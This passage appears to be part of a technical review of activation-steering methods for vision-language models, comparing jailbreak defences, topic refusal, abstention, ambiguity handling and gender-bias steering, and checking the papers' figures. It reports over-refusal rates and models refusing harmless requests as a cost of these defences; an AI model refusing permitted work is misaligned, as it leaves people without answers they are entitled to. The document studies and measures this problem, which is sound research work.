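ASTRA lowered scores by 2.5 to 3.6 points on every model here, more than its developers found. The two evaluations didn't use identical models, and Zeng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so the results don't strictly conflict. On Qwen2.5-VL, ASTRA lowered the recognition score by only 0.4 points, but reading fell by 6.6, spatial reasoning by 7.0 and mathematics by 8.1. This would be expected if h₀, which was built from questions about what an image shows, suits recognition better than other tasks. However, the other two models don't show this pattern, and MM-Vet has only about 26 mathematics questions, so an 8-point loss there equals about two answers.

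With SafeSteer, the total score stayed within 0.3 points of the unsteered score on two models and rose by 1.7 points on LLaVA-1.5. The gain might be because SafeSteer steers harmless requests away from refusal. MiniGPT-4's reading score fell by 2.9 points, although its total barely changed.

Zeng and colleagues also added the parts of their method to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time. Putting the safety prefix on every input cut harmful answers from 201 to 68, but the MM-Vet score fell from 28.1 to 9.2. Using the classifier to apply the prefix only to suspicious inputs restored the score to 27.8, with the same 68 harmful answers. The comparison shows how much of the protection for ordinary requests comes from the classifier, although it tests a prefix rather than activation steering.

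SafeSteer's classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on all three models, where AUROC is the probability that it rates a random harmful input as riskier than a random harmless one. But all the harmless inputs in this test came from MM-Vet, the benchmark that also supplies the utility score. MM-Vet's questions are about everyday pictures, charts and sums, and few of them look like attacks. If the classifier correctly rates these questions as harmless, the utility score will look good even if the classifier flags other harmless requests, such as questions about a photograph of a kitchen knife. SafeSteer's main results include no over-refusal set that could detect this.

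SafeSteer's comparison includes SCANS, another gated method, designed to reduce exaggerated caution in text-only models. On VLMs, SCANS lowered the MM-Vet total by 3.5 to 7.5 points. A gate that works for text may not work when the request includes an image.

### NullSteer: no change to a sample of harmless activations

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with a mathematical constraint. Its method, NullSteer, learns a steering map that outputs exactly zero for a sample of harmless activations.

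Suppose the harmless sample contains two activations, (2, 0) and (5, 0). Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The null space of the sample is the set of directions at right angles to every column. To find it, compute

HHᵀ = [29, 0; 0, 0]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The 29 is 2² + 5², the total squared size of the sample along the first axis. The zero at the bottom right means that neither activation has any component along the second axis, so the null space is that axis. In more dimensions, the eigenvalues of HHᵀ provide the same information for each direction.

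The next step is to build a projection P that keeps only the null-space part of an activation. Here P turns (x, y) into (0, y). Both harmless activations become (0, 0).

Now take a harmful request with activation (3, 2), and suppose that a shift of (−1, 4) would make the model refuse. The projection leaves (0, 2), so the method needs a matrix M that turns (0, 2) into (−1, 4). One that does so turns (0, y) into (−0.5y, 2y). The complete rule is

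h′ = h + λMPh

With the steering strength λ set to 1, the harmful request's activation moves to (2, 6). The harmless activation (5, 0) doesn't move, because Ph is zero and so M produces no shift. Constant steering would have moved it to (4, 4).

The guarantee covers the sampled activations and any weighted sum of them, which in the example means the whole first axis. Suppose a new harmless request, a picture of someone slicing onions, has activation (4, 1), which the guarantee does not cover. The projection leaves (0, 1), and the model's activation moves by (−0.5, 2), half as far as for the harmful request. Whether the model then refuses depends on where its refusal boundary lies.

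Real activations leave far more room for such cases. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, each has 5,120 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues report that utility stops improving at about 8 harmless activations. If the sample contains 8, the guarantee covers at most 8 of 5,120 independent directions. A larger sample would protect more requests but leave fewer directions for steering, and 5,120 independent samples would leave none. Zhu and colleagues also treat directions with near-zero eigenvalues as part of the null space, so even sampled activations can shift slightly, and λ multiplies the shift. Long answers create more chances for unintended shifts, because each generated token produces a new activation that wasn't in the sample.

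The fitted matrix M gives some protection beyond the guarantee. The paper's solution implies that the shift in a new activation depends on its dot products with the projected activations of the 96 harmful training examples. If all those products are zero, the activation does not shift. This should protect a holiday photograph that has little in common with the harmful examples, but it gives less protection to harmless requests that resemble them, which are most at risk of over-refusal.

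Zhu and colleagues tested the same three models on the same three benchmarks as ASTRA's developers. They don't give the sizes of the harmless test sets.

| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.40 → 21.05 | 35.90 → 36.25 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.62 → 31.20 | 72.94 → 73.56 | 98.0 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 → 49.02 | 78.00 → 78.82 | 73.6 → 74.5 |

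The paper reports an MM-Vet gain on MiniGPT-4 and says the other two models show similar trends, but both of their scores fell. All three changes are small, and NullSteer beats ASTRA on MM-Vet by less than a point on every model.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Zhu and colleagues probably copied the unsteered and ASTRA scores from the ASTRA paper. All of them match to the last decimal, and a new run would be unlikely to reproduce them all, because MiniGPT-4 samples its answers at random and a language model grades MM-Vet. ASTRA's developers had drawn 100 MM-Vet questions at random, and unless NullSteer was tested on the same 100, the difference in scores isn't a collateral loss in the strict sense.

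The XSTest scores raise the same doubt. With 250 questions, each question is worth 0.4 points, and all the copied scores are multiples of 0.4. Two of the NullSteer scores, 87.8 and 74.5, are not. These two scores could be averages over several runs, or they could come from a different number of questions.

Zhu and colleagues varied the steering strength on MiniGPT-4 and found that its MM-Vet score stayed stable while harmful answers fell sharply. Testing several strengths gives better evidence than testing one, but MiniGPT-4 scores only about 19 on MM-Vet, so it has little ability to lose.

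### CR-VLM: refusing by topic

CR-VLM, a method from Yang and colleagues, lets the operator choose what the model should refuse. A school, for example, might want a model that answers biology questions and refuses everything else. The method first computes a refusal vector by appending "Sorry," to requests outside the permitted topic. A small network then learns to produce a change suited to each activation and a gate value that should be near zero for permitted requests.

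The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Idefics3-8B and InstructBLIP-7B. The questions came from ScienceQA and MMMU, with 200 inside the permitted topic and 200 outside it for testing, and the same numbers for training. The table gives percentages based on human counts for the smaller LLaVA. The last column comes from an experiment that left out the term of the training objective that pushes the average changes for permitted and forbidden requests into unrelated directions.

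| Permitted topic | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests refused | Permitted requests refused, without the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.0 |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 99.5 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 93.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics (MMMU) | 97.0 | 9.5 | 80.5 |
| Art theory (MMMU) | 97.5 | 1.5 | 91.0 |
| Geography (MMMU) | 93.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 |

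Without the extra term, the model refuses nearly everything, so the gate alone does not prevent over-refusal. The gate's contribution is less clear, because for biology the paper reports the same figure, 97.0 per cent, for removing the whole mechanism against over-refusal and for removing only the extra term.

Over-refusal was highest in mathematics, at 6.0 to 10.5 per cent across the four models. Some of these refusals may not be due to steering. In one example, the unsteered model refused no requests, whether permitted or forbidden, but the main results don't include unsteered rates, so they don't show how much steering increased over-refusal in mathematics.

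Two of the baselines, neither of them input-dependent, made the smaller LLaVA refuse more often, but it refused a larger share of permitted requests than of forbidden ones. When the topic was MMMU geography, Persona, which adds a constant vector, made the model refuse 33.0 per cent of forbidden requests and 44.0 per cent of permitted ones. When the topic was mathematics, a written instruction made it refuse 18.0 per cent of forbidden requests and 35.0 per cent of permitted ones.

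Yang and colleagues combine the two rates in one number, the MB-Score:

MB-Score = 2 · RR · (1 − ORR) / (RR + 1 − ORR)

RR is the refusal rate on requests that the model should refuse, and ORR is the over-refusal rate. The formula is the harmonic mean of RR and the share of harmless requests that the model accepts. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing, which is sensible. But very different systems can get the same score. Consider two invented ones:

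| System | RR | ORR | MB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

System A refuses 98% of the requests that should be refused and answers 80% of the harmless ones, while System B refuses 80% and answers 98%. Both have an MB-Score of 2 × 0.98 × 0.80 / 1.78, or about 0.88. If each system receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 should be refused, A wrongly answers 2 and wrongly refuses 1,980, while B wrongly answers 20 and wrongly refuses 198. An operator worried about dangerous chemistry might choose A, but a museum guide that refused a fifth of its visitors' questions would be nearly useless. The MB-Score gives both rates equal weight, regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is or how rare harmful requests are.

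The score also doesn't measure whether the accepted requests get correct answers. CR-VLM changes activations at about 20 layers of the smaller LLaVA, which could easily affect accuracy. ScienceQA and MMMU both come with answer keys, so Yang and colleagues could have graded the same responses for accuracy, but they scored only refusals.

### Were the harmless requests difficult enough?

A useful over-refusal test needs harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about a medical photograph of a wound or a picture of a knife in a kitchen. The main results for the four defences don't include a separate score for pictures like these. XSTest's difficult cases depend on wording, so they can't show whether a harmless picture triggers a refusal. CR-VLM's permitted questions differ from the forbidden ones by school subject, and the permitted ones don't look harmful.

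In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) describe an earlier test with difficult images, MOSSBench, which has 300 harmless requests. For their own test, they asked 18 unsteered VLMs to describe images of written instructions. Half of the 2,400 original images showed a harmful instruction, and the other half showed a harmless rewrite of one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which SafeSteer's developers also used, refused 0.5 per cent of the harmless versions and 20.9 per cent of the harmful ones, even though it was only asked to describe them. GPT-4.1 refused 0.6 per cent of the harmless versions and 70.4 per cent of the harmful ones.

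Not all of these refusals are mistakes. Ren and colleagues consider a description with a warning the best response, and their refusal rate seems to include such responses, since their human baseline scores 100 per cent on both measures. Only 2.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses met that standard, so at least 18 per cent were probably less helpful refusals. A model that already refuses this often has many requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, so even a little steering could change its answers. This change would barely show up in a test on ordinary pictures.

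Such a test would also need to present images the same way with and without steering. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on how a user attaches the image and on properties of the image unrelated to the request.

There is also little evidence on difficult ordinary tasks. Only SafeSteer reports reading separately from other abilities, and none of the four main evaluations uses a dedicated reading benchmark such as TextVQA or OCRBench. Multi-step problems appear among MM-Vet's few mathematics questions and in CR-VLM's MMMU questions, but nobody scored the MMMU answers. Longer answers could matter too. Zeng and colleagues found that steering more tokens generally improved LLaVA's defence but lowered its MM-Vet score, and they chose to steer only the first 30. ASTRA does not limit the number of tokens it steers.

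## Steering a model to say that a question cannot be answered: reading a trade-off curve

A model may also need to decline a harmless question because it lacks the evidence to answer. If someone asks what colour the dog is and there is no dog in the picture, the model should abstain. VLMs often answer anyway. Steering can make them abstain more often, but they may then also abstain on questions they would have answered correctly. A program can score both outcomes exactly, so this is a good case for learning to read a trade-off curve.

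### How Dr. No works

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B with features from an SAE. To find the features, they built 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, each with "Unanswerable" as one of four options. Of these, 5,000 can be answered. The other 20,000 are split equally among four kinds: questions that belong to a different picture, questions about an absent object, questions with a false premise, and questions whose options omit the correct answer. They kept only the questions that the unsteered model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active when the model abstained and features that were more active when it answered.

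Write v_A for the sum of the directions of the top three abstention features, each scaled to length one, and v_C for the same sum over the top three answering features. The update at one layer is

h′ = h + α g (v_A − v_C)

The gate g depends on u, the average activation of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ) / T))

Here τ lies halfway between the average u for abstentions and the average u for answers, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. A typical unanswerable question therefore gives (u − τ)/T = 2 and g = 0.88, while a typical answerable one gives −2 and g = 0.12. The gate never closes completely, so a typical answerable question still receives about an eighth of the push.

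The method steers every image and text token in the prompt but none of the generated tokens. The model only has to reply with a letter, so the tests could not have detected damage to fluency.

### What the gain costs

UNK-VQA contains ordinary questions about images and altered versions that can't be answered from the image, for example because a noun has been swapped. Hasanov and colleagues summarise the two accuracies by their harmonic mean, the same formula the MB-Score uses for refusals. The table gives percentages.

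| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Dense steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

Dense steering uses the same formula but takes its directions straight from the activations, without an SAE. For Dr. No, the harmonic mean is

2 × 31.5 × 50.3 / (31.5 + 50.3) = 38.7

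The harmonic mean rose by 3.5 points, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.0 points, or 16 per cent of the original score. The model correctly abstained on 17.1 more unanswerable questions per 100. If every mistake is equally bad, Dr. No gives more correct responses than the unsteered model only when more than about 26 per cent of the questions are unanswerable. The harmonic mean doesn't take the proportion of unanswerable questions into account.

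The prompt told the model not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" if a key object was missing or the question made no sense. The model then abstained on nearly every question. A milder instruction might have worked better, so this one prompt is a weak test of prompting.

One of the paper's checks suggests that wording matters a lot. Hasanov and colleagues replaced the option "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information" and report that steering raised the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4. But the accuracies in the same table give a mean of 38.4 for the unsteered model (from 32.9 and 46.1) and 36.4 for the steered model (from 25.6 and 63.0). If the accuracies are right, steering lowered the mean by 2 points, and rewording one option raised the unsteered model's mean almost as much as Dr. No did with the original wording. The error could also be in the accuracies, since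 the means for the other two wordings match their accuracies.

### Reading the curve

A single table row shows only one operating point, but Hasanov and colleagues also ran Dr. No on UNK-VQA at seven steering strengths, which gives a trade-off curve. In the next table, the loss is the fall in accuracy on answerable questions and the gain is the rise in accuracy on unanswerable ones, both compared with the unsteered model.

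| Strength | Loss | Gain | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 36.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 11.6 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 38.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 17.1 | 38.7 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 21.2 | 38.2 |

On a plot of gain against loss, a good method's curve rises steeply, and a sharp bend marks the strength beyond which each further point gained brings a much larger loss. This curve is almost a straight line, with 2.6 to 2.9 points gained for each point lost, so it has no such bend.

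The harmonic mean is highest at strength 5, but it stays within half a point from strength 3 to 7, and the 95 per cent interval for the score at strength 5 is 38.0 to 39.5. The data therefore don't show that 5 is the best strength. An operator who cares most about answerable questions could choose 3 and keep two more correct answers per 100, with almost the same mean.

A curve also lets us compare methods by their gains at about the same loss, which is fairer than comparing each method's best mean. The next table does this for dense steering and two methods that don't change the activations. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and rejects the answer if the model gives "True" a low probability. A logit bias adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option just before the model chooses.

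| Alternative | Its loss | Its gain | Dr. No's loss | Dr. No's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense steering, strength 3 | 4.4 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Dense steering, strength 4 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| P(True) | 7.1 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| Logit bias of 1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| Logit bias of 2 | 8.1 | 20.6 | 8.0 | 21.2 |

The second row compares the two methods at equal gain, because no strength of Dr. No causes as much loss as dense steering at strength 4. Dense steering is as good as Dr. No when the steering is mild, so the SAE only helps when the steering is stronger. Dr. No beats P(True) by about 4 points at the same loss.

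Of all the comparisons, the logit bias most weakens the case for Dr. No. The main results use a bias of 1, which does much worse than steering. A bias of 2 comes within a point of Dr. No at strength 7, even though it only makes the model more likely to abstain, whatever the image shows. Most of the gain at that end of the curve may therefore come from a general preference for abstaining.

As a control, Hasanov and colleagues steered with randomly chosen SAE features. This gave a harmonic mean of 35.6, close to the unsteered 35.2, so the gain depends on which features are selected. But they report only the mean for this control. Random steering could have lowered the score on answerable questions and raised it enough on unanswerable ones to offset the loss.

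### Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions

A model that abstains more often will catch more unanswerable questions even if it can't tell them apart from answerable ones. Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version tests whether it can. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the MM-UPD benchmark by making questions from an existing benchmark unsolvable in three ways. They removed the correct option from 820 questions, replaced the options in 919 with those from an unrelated question, and paired 356 with an unrelated image. Dual accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the original question correctly and abstains on the altered one.

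Dual accuracy can reveal a weakness that ordinary accuracy does not. LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly answered 74.4 per cent of the original questions in the first set when given a prompt tuned for accuracy, but its dual accuracy was 0.6 per cent when Miyai and colleagues gave it no hint that it could abstain.

The table gives dual accuracy for LLaVA-1.6 in the experiments of Hasanov and colleagues. The log-probability threshold rejects an answer if the model gave its tokens too low a probability.

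| Method | Absent answer | Unrelated options | Unrelated image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 38.4 |
| Abstention prompt | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Log-probability threshold | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 48.1 |
| Dr. No | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| Dr. No with the prompt | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

Dr. No improves on the abstention prompt in all three sets, as Hasanov and colleagues write, but only when they add steering to the prompt. On its own, Dr. No beats the prompt and the threshold only when the image is unrelated to the question.

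Steering works by far the least well on questions with absent answers. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that this is because the features detect mismatches, and a question with an absent answer still fits its picture. But a fifth of the questions they used to mine the features were of this kind. Their filter may explain the weak result. It kept an unanswerable question only if the unsteered model already abstained on it, and LLaVA abstained on only 32.3 per cent of MM-UPD's absent-answer questions. The features may therefore come mostly from easier kinds of unanswerable question.

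Dual accuracy has a limitation too, because it doesn't reflect how often questions lack a correct option. On the absent-answer set, the threshold cut accuracy on the original questions from 81.1 to 61.6 per cent, while Dr. No cut it only to 80.4. The threshold detected 78.7 per cent of the altered questions and Dr. No 40.9. If every mistake counts equally, the threshold is better only when more than a third of questions lack a correct option. In most uses the share is probably far smaller, so Dr. No could be the better choice despite its lower dual accuracy.

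Some of the dual scores also conflict with the accuracies beside them. In the set with unrelated options, Dr. No failed 22.1 per cent of the original questions and 22.6 per cent of the altered ones. At most 44.7 per cent of pairs can contain a failure, so dual accuracy should be at least 55.3 per cent, but the paper reports 45.5. The unsteered model's scores have the same problem. The benchmark repeats each question with the options in different positions and requires a correct response every time. The paper may have applied this rule to the dual scores but not to the separate accuracies, which could explain the conflict. The dual scores are still comparable with each other if every method was scored the same way.

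Hasanov and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller VLM. On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised the harmonic mean from 19.5 to 39.6, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 43.4 to 32.4 per cent, almost twice the loss on LLaVA. Dr. No lost its advantage with unrelated images, scoring 50.7 compared with 55.9 for a threshold on the model's uncertainty.

### Why the best strength moved from 5 to 2

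Hasanov and colleagues chose a strength of 2 for MM-UPD and 5 for UNK-VQA. They made both choices on separate validation data. The data for MM-UPD came from *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025), which trains a small extra layer to help VLMs recognise unanswerable questions. In a later sweep on MM-UPD itself, dual accuracy also peaked at 2. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that MM-UPD is more sensitive to over-steering than UNK-VQA.

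But the summary scores for the two benchmarks differ, and this alone can move the peak. Suppose a model is tested on ten pairs. Before steering, it answers eight originals correctly and abstains on four altered questions, all from pairs whose original it got right. The harmonic mean is 53 and dual accuracy is 40. After steering, it answers seven originals correctly and abstains on six altered questions, but only three pairs are correct on both sides. The harmonic mean rises to 65 and dual accuracy falls to 30. The other three abstentions raise the harmonic mean but don't count toward dual accuracy, because the model fails the originals in those pairs, perhaps by abstaining on them too.

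The next table gives both scores for the MM-UPD sweep, averaged over the three sets. The harmonic means are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Strength | Dual accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 | 64.9 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 73.0 |
| 6 | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| 7 | 32.6 | 68.7 |

The strength with the highest harmonic mean on MM-UPD is 5 or 6, about the same as on UNK-VQA. At strength 5, dual accuracy is almost back to its unsteered level. An engineer could therefore use the same responses to justify a strength of either 2 or 5.

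The two sweeps also steer at different layers, 24 for UNK-VQA and 16 for MM-UPD, and the same strength has different effects at different layers. With dense steering at a strength of 3, LLaVA answered 33.1 per cent of UNK-VQA's answerable questions correctly when steered at layer 24 but only 1.6 per cent at layer 16. A strength of 2 at layer 16 may therefore not be milder than a higher strength at layer 24.

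The prompts may differ too. According to its caption, the MM-UPD sweep used the abstention prompt, while the UNK-VQA sweep did not. The caption is probably wrong, because the row for strength 2 exactly matches the main results without the prompt.

The dense steering experiments are a better test of the sensitivity claim because they cover both benchmarks at the same layer and strengths. At layer 24, UNK-VQA's harmonic mean and MM-UPD's average dual accuracy both peak at strength 3. At strength 5, accuracy on answerable questions is about 10 points below the unsteered level on both benchmarks. The drop from strength 3 to 5 is larger on MM-UPD, at 9.0 points against 5.8, but most of it comes from the set with unrelated images. These results give little support to the claim that MM-UPD is more sensitive overall. Running Dr. No itself at one layer on both benchmarks would settle the question.

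### The cost of the SAE itself

An SAE usually reconstructs an activation with some error. Rajaram and colleagues, who trained the SAEs that Dr. No uses, measured the effect of this error by replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions, without steering. They tested the model on MMMU, a harder version called MMMU-Pro, and A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge.

Replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing all tokens lowered it to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent responses. Rajaram and colleagues blame the training data, which was mostly captions with simple instructions rather than complex multiple-choice questions. An engineer who steers by editing the features and passing on the reconstruction could therefore severely degrade the model before any steering takes effect.

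Dr. No avoids this loss because it adds feature directions to the original activation. Suppose h is (10, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (9, 1). Adding 2 along the second axis to the original gives (10, 6). Adding it to the reconstruction gives (9, 3), which lacks the (1, 3) that the SAE failed to capture. The missing part may contain information the model needs to understand the question.

Adding directions keeps SAE reconstruction error out of the activation, but the gate still depends on the SAE. It uses SAE features at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, the kind of input on which the reconstructions failed. The features do carry a useful signal there, since a single one at layer 24 separated abstentions from answers in the mining data with an AUROC of 0.998. But the absent-answer results suggest that a feature can work well on questions like those used to select it and fail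 on others.

### AmbiSteer: changing answers to ambiguous questions only

A question can also have several reasonable answers. If a picture shows three men and the user asks, "What is the man holding?", a good response asks which man the user means or gives an answer for each. If the picture shows only one man, both responses would annoy the user. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) try to change how three VLMs, each with about 8 billion parameters, respond to ambiguous questions without changing their other responses.

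The method derives a steering vector from pairs of responses, one that deals with the ambiguity and one that simply picks a person or object. A linear classifier predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether the question is ambiguous. If it is, the method adds the vector at layers 20 to 24 for every generated token. If not, it steers in the opposite direction, much as SafeSteer does for requests it classifies as harmless. The method also prompts the model to look out for ambiguity.

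Each test set contains 300 ambiguous and 300 clear questions. ClearVQA tests whether the model asks for clarification, and AQuA tests whether it gives an answer for each person or object the question could refer to. A response counts as correct if it does this when the question is ambiguous, or doesn't when the question is clear. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. The last column shows the result when the true labels replace the classifier.

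| Test | Prompt only | Prompt and constant steering | AmbiSteer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA | 59.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 92.0 |
| AQuA | 63.6 | 62.1 | 79.9 | 83.3 |

Constant steering with the prompt produced the target behaviour on 86.4 per cent of ambiguous questions but also on 66.3 per cent of clear ones. AmbiSteer's rates were 73.6 and 17.0 per cent. The classifier therefore removed most of the unwanted behaviour and some of the intended behaviour.

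The main comparison leaves out a simpler method, using the classifier to decide whether to add the prompt, without steering. Without the prompt, the models almost never asked for clarification on ClearVQA, so most clear questions should get direct answers under this method. Steering would probably still help Qwen3-VL on ambiguous questions, where it asked for clarification in 44 per cent of cases with the prompt alone and 92 per cent with constant steering added. Molmo2 has less to gain because it already followed the prompt well.

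Riedler and colleagues chose the steering strengths using 300 other ambiguous questions from each dataset. For positive steering, they took the strength with the highest rate of the target behaviour, as long as no more than 5 per cent of responses became highly repetitive. For negative steering, they took the strength with the lowest rate under the same limit. This rule limits one kind of damage to fluency, but it does not take into account performance on clear questions, where the collateral loss occurs, so a different strength might have given a better balance.

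The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a direct but wrong answer to a clear question counts as a success. When an annotator checked AmbiSteer's responses to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions per model, 26 to 31 showed the right behaviour and matched the picture, while another 9 to 16 showed the right behaviour but contained factual errors. The annotator didn't check unsteered responses, so we can't tell how many of these errors steering caused. ClearVQA includes reference answers, so researchers could measure accuracy on its clear questions with and without steering.

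The classifier was right for 93.8 per cent of AQuA questions but only 77.2 per cent of ClearVQA questions, and a mistake makes the method steer in the wrong direction. Even the AQuA figure may not hold for real users' questions. A classifier that saw only the question text reached 83.7 per cent on AQuA, so the wording alone often indicates the right label. A fairer test would pair the same question with one image that makes it ambiguous and another that makes it clear.

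## Steering against social bias: a bound on the loss and what it guarantees

When a question could refer to more than one person, a VLM often picks one, and their gender can affect its choice. Suppose a blind user sends a picture of a man and a woman, both dressed as doctors, and asks, "Who is the doctor?" A model that nearly always names the man is relying on a stereotype. Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), a method developed largely at Apple (Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), steers VLMs to name the man and the woman equally often. It comes with a theorem that bounds how much capability the steering can remove.

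### Bias in each occupation and bias overall

Paes and colleagues show the model pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and ask it either to identify the person with a given occupation or to decide whom to hire for it. In ambiguous pairs both people have the same occupation, so the model's choice reveals bias. In unambiguous pairs the occupations differ, so there is a right answer and steering can lower the model's accuracy.

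For each occupation o, they calculate

Δ(o) = P(stereotypical choice) − P(counter-stereotypical choice)

Per-occupation bias is the average of |Δ(o)| over all occupations. The stereotype gap is the average of Δ(o) with the signs kept, weighted by how often each occupation appears.

Suppose a model picks the man in 80 per cent of doctor pairs and 80 per cent of nurse pairs. For doctors, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For nurses, the stereotypical choice is the woman, so Δ is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The stereotype gap is zero even though the model strongly favours men for both jobs, while the per-occupation bias is 0.6, or 60 per cent.

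This happens in real models too. When choosing whom to hire, unsteered Gemma-3-12B had a stereotype gap of only 0.8 per cent but a per-occupation bias of 36.7 per cent. CAA cut the gap of the smaller Gemma-3-4B from 13.5 to 0.1 per cent, but its per-occupation bias rose from 28.8 to 43.0 per cent. This is probably because CAA pushes every choice away from the stereotype, which reduces bias in occupations where the model follows the stereotype but increases it where the model already does the opposite.

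Chance keeps per-occupation bias above zero even for an unbiased model. If a model chose by tossing a coin on 100 pairs per occupation, |Δ| would average about 8 per cent. The standard errors in the paper suggest roughly that many pairs per occupation, so the lowest biases it reports may be close to the lowest the test can show.

### How DSO learns what to change

DSO steers the outputs of the LayerNorms, the steps that rescale activations inside each layer of the language model. It uses

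h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector a stretches or shrinks each number in the activation, b shifts it, and λ is the steering strength. With h = (2, 4), a = (0.5, 0), b = (0, −1) and λ = 1, the result is (3, 3). At λ = 0.5 it is (2.5, 3.5).

CAA computes its vector from a fixed formula, but DSO finds a and b by reinforcement learning, which tries changes and keeps those that increase the reward. The training uses only 600 ambiguous pairs. The reward is −1 if a choice matches the model's more common choice for that occupation, stereotypical or not, and +1 otherwise. If the model picks the man in 80 per cent of doctor pairs, its average reward is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which equals −|Δ|. Raising the reward therefore lowers the bias if every occupation has the same number of pairs.

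Two further terms are meant to protect other abilities. The first penalizes the total size of the entries in a and b, which pushes entries that contribute little to zero and makes the steering sparse. The second is a limit δ on how far the steered model's answers may diverge from the unsteered model's.

Paes and colleagues report that steering 60 per cent of the LayerNorm neurons reduces bias nearly as much as steering all of them, and that this changes less than 0.005 per cent of the model's parameters. That share is small because LayerNorms contain very few of a model's parameters, but nearly all of its computation passes through them, so changing them can still do a lot of damage. A steering vector with 4,000 entries is less than 0.0001 per cent of the size of a model with 7 billion parameters, and it can still ruin the output if it is strong enough.

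This experiment plots bias against the share of neurons steered, without a capability score, so it doesn't test whether sparsity limits damage, though it may well do so. Comparing sparse and dense versions of DSO at the same level of bias would show whether the sparse version preserves more capability.

### What the steering cost

The next table gives results for identifying occupations in SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of matched pictures of men and women. Paes and colleagues report results for each model at a moderate strength and at full strength, λ = 1. All scores are percentages.

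| Model | λ | Per-occupation bias | Unambiguous accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6 | 32.7 → 22.9 | 95.7 → 95.1 | 41.3 → 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.0 | 32.7 → 15.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 41.3 → 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2 | 25.8 → 15.4 | 96.5 → 95.7 | 46.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.0 | 25.8 → 8.7 | 96.5 → 80.0 | 46.0 → 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 26.9 → 23.5 | 92.4 → 90.5 | 40.2 → 41.0 |
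| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 | 26.9 → 10.7 | 92.4 → 82.8 | 40.2 → 39.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.8 | 26.5 → 19.3 | 95.4 → 95.9 | 46.7 → 48.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 26.5 → 15.0 | 95.4 → 95.4 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.4 | 30.2 → 24.6 | 94.8 → 94.2 | 37.0 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.0 | 30.2 → 23.4 | 94.8 → 88.0 | 37.0 → 36.6 |

At moderate strength, DSO reduces bias in all five models with little measured loss. But Paes and colleagues chose that strength to keep the MMMU score within one standard error (about 1.6 points) of the unsteered score, so the stable MMMU scores are a result of the selection rule. The small losses in unambiguous accuracy are better evidence that DSO does little damage to capability, because that measure wasn't part of the rule.

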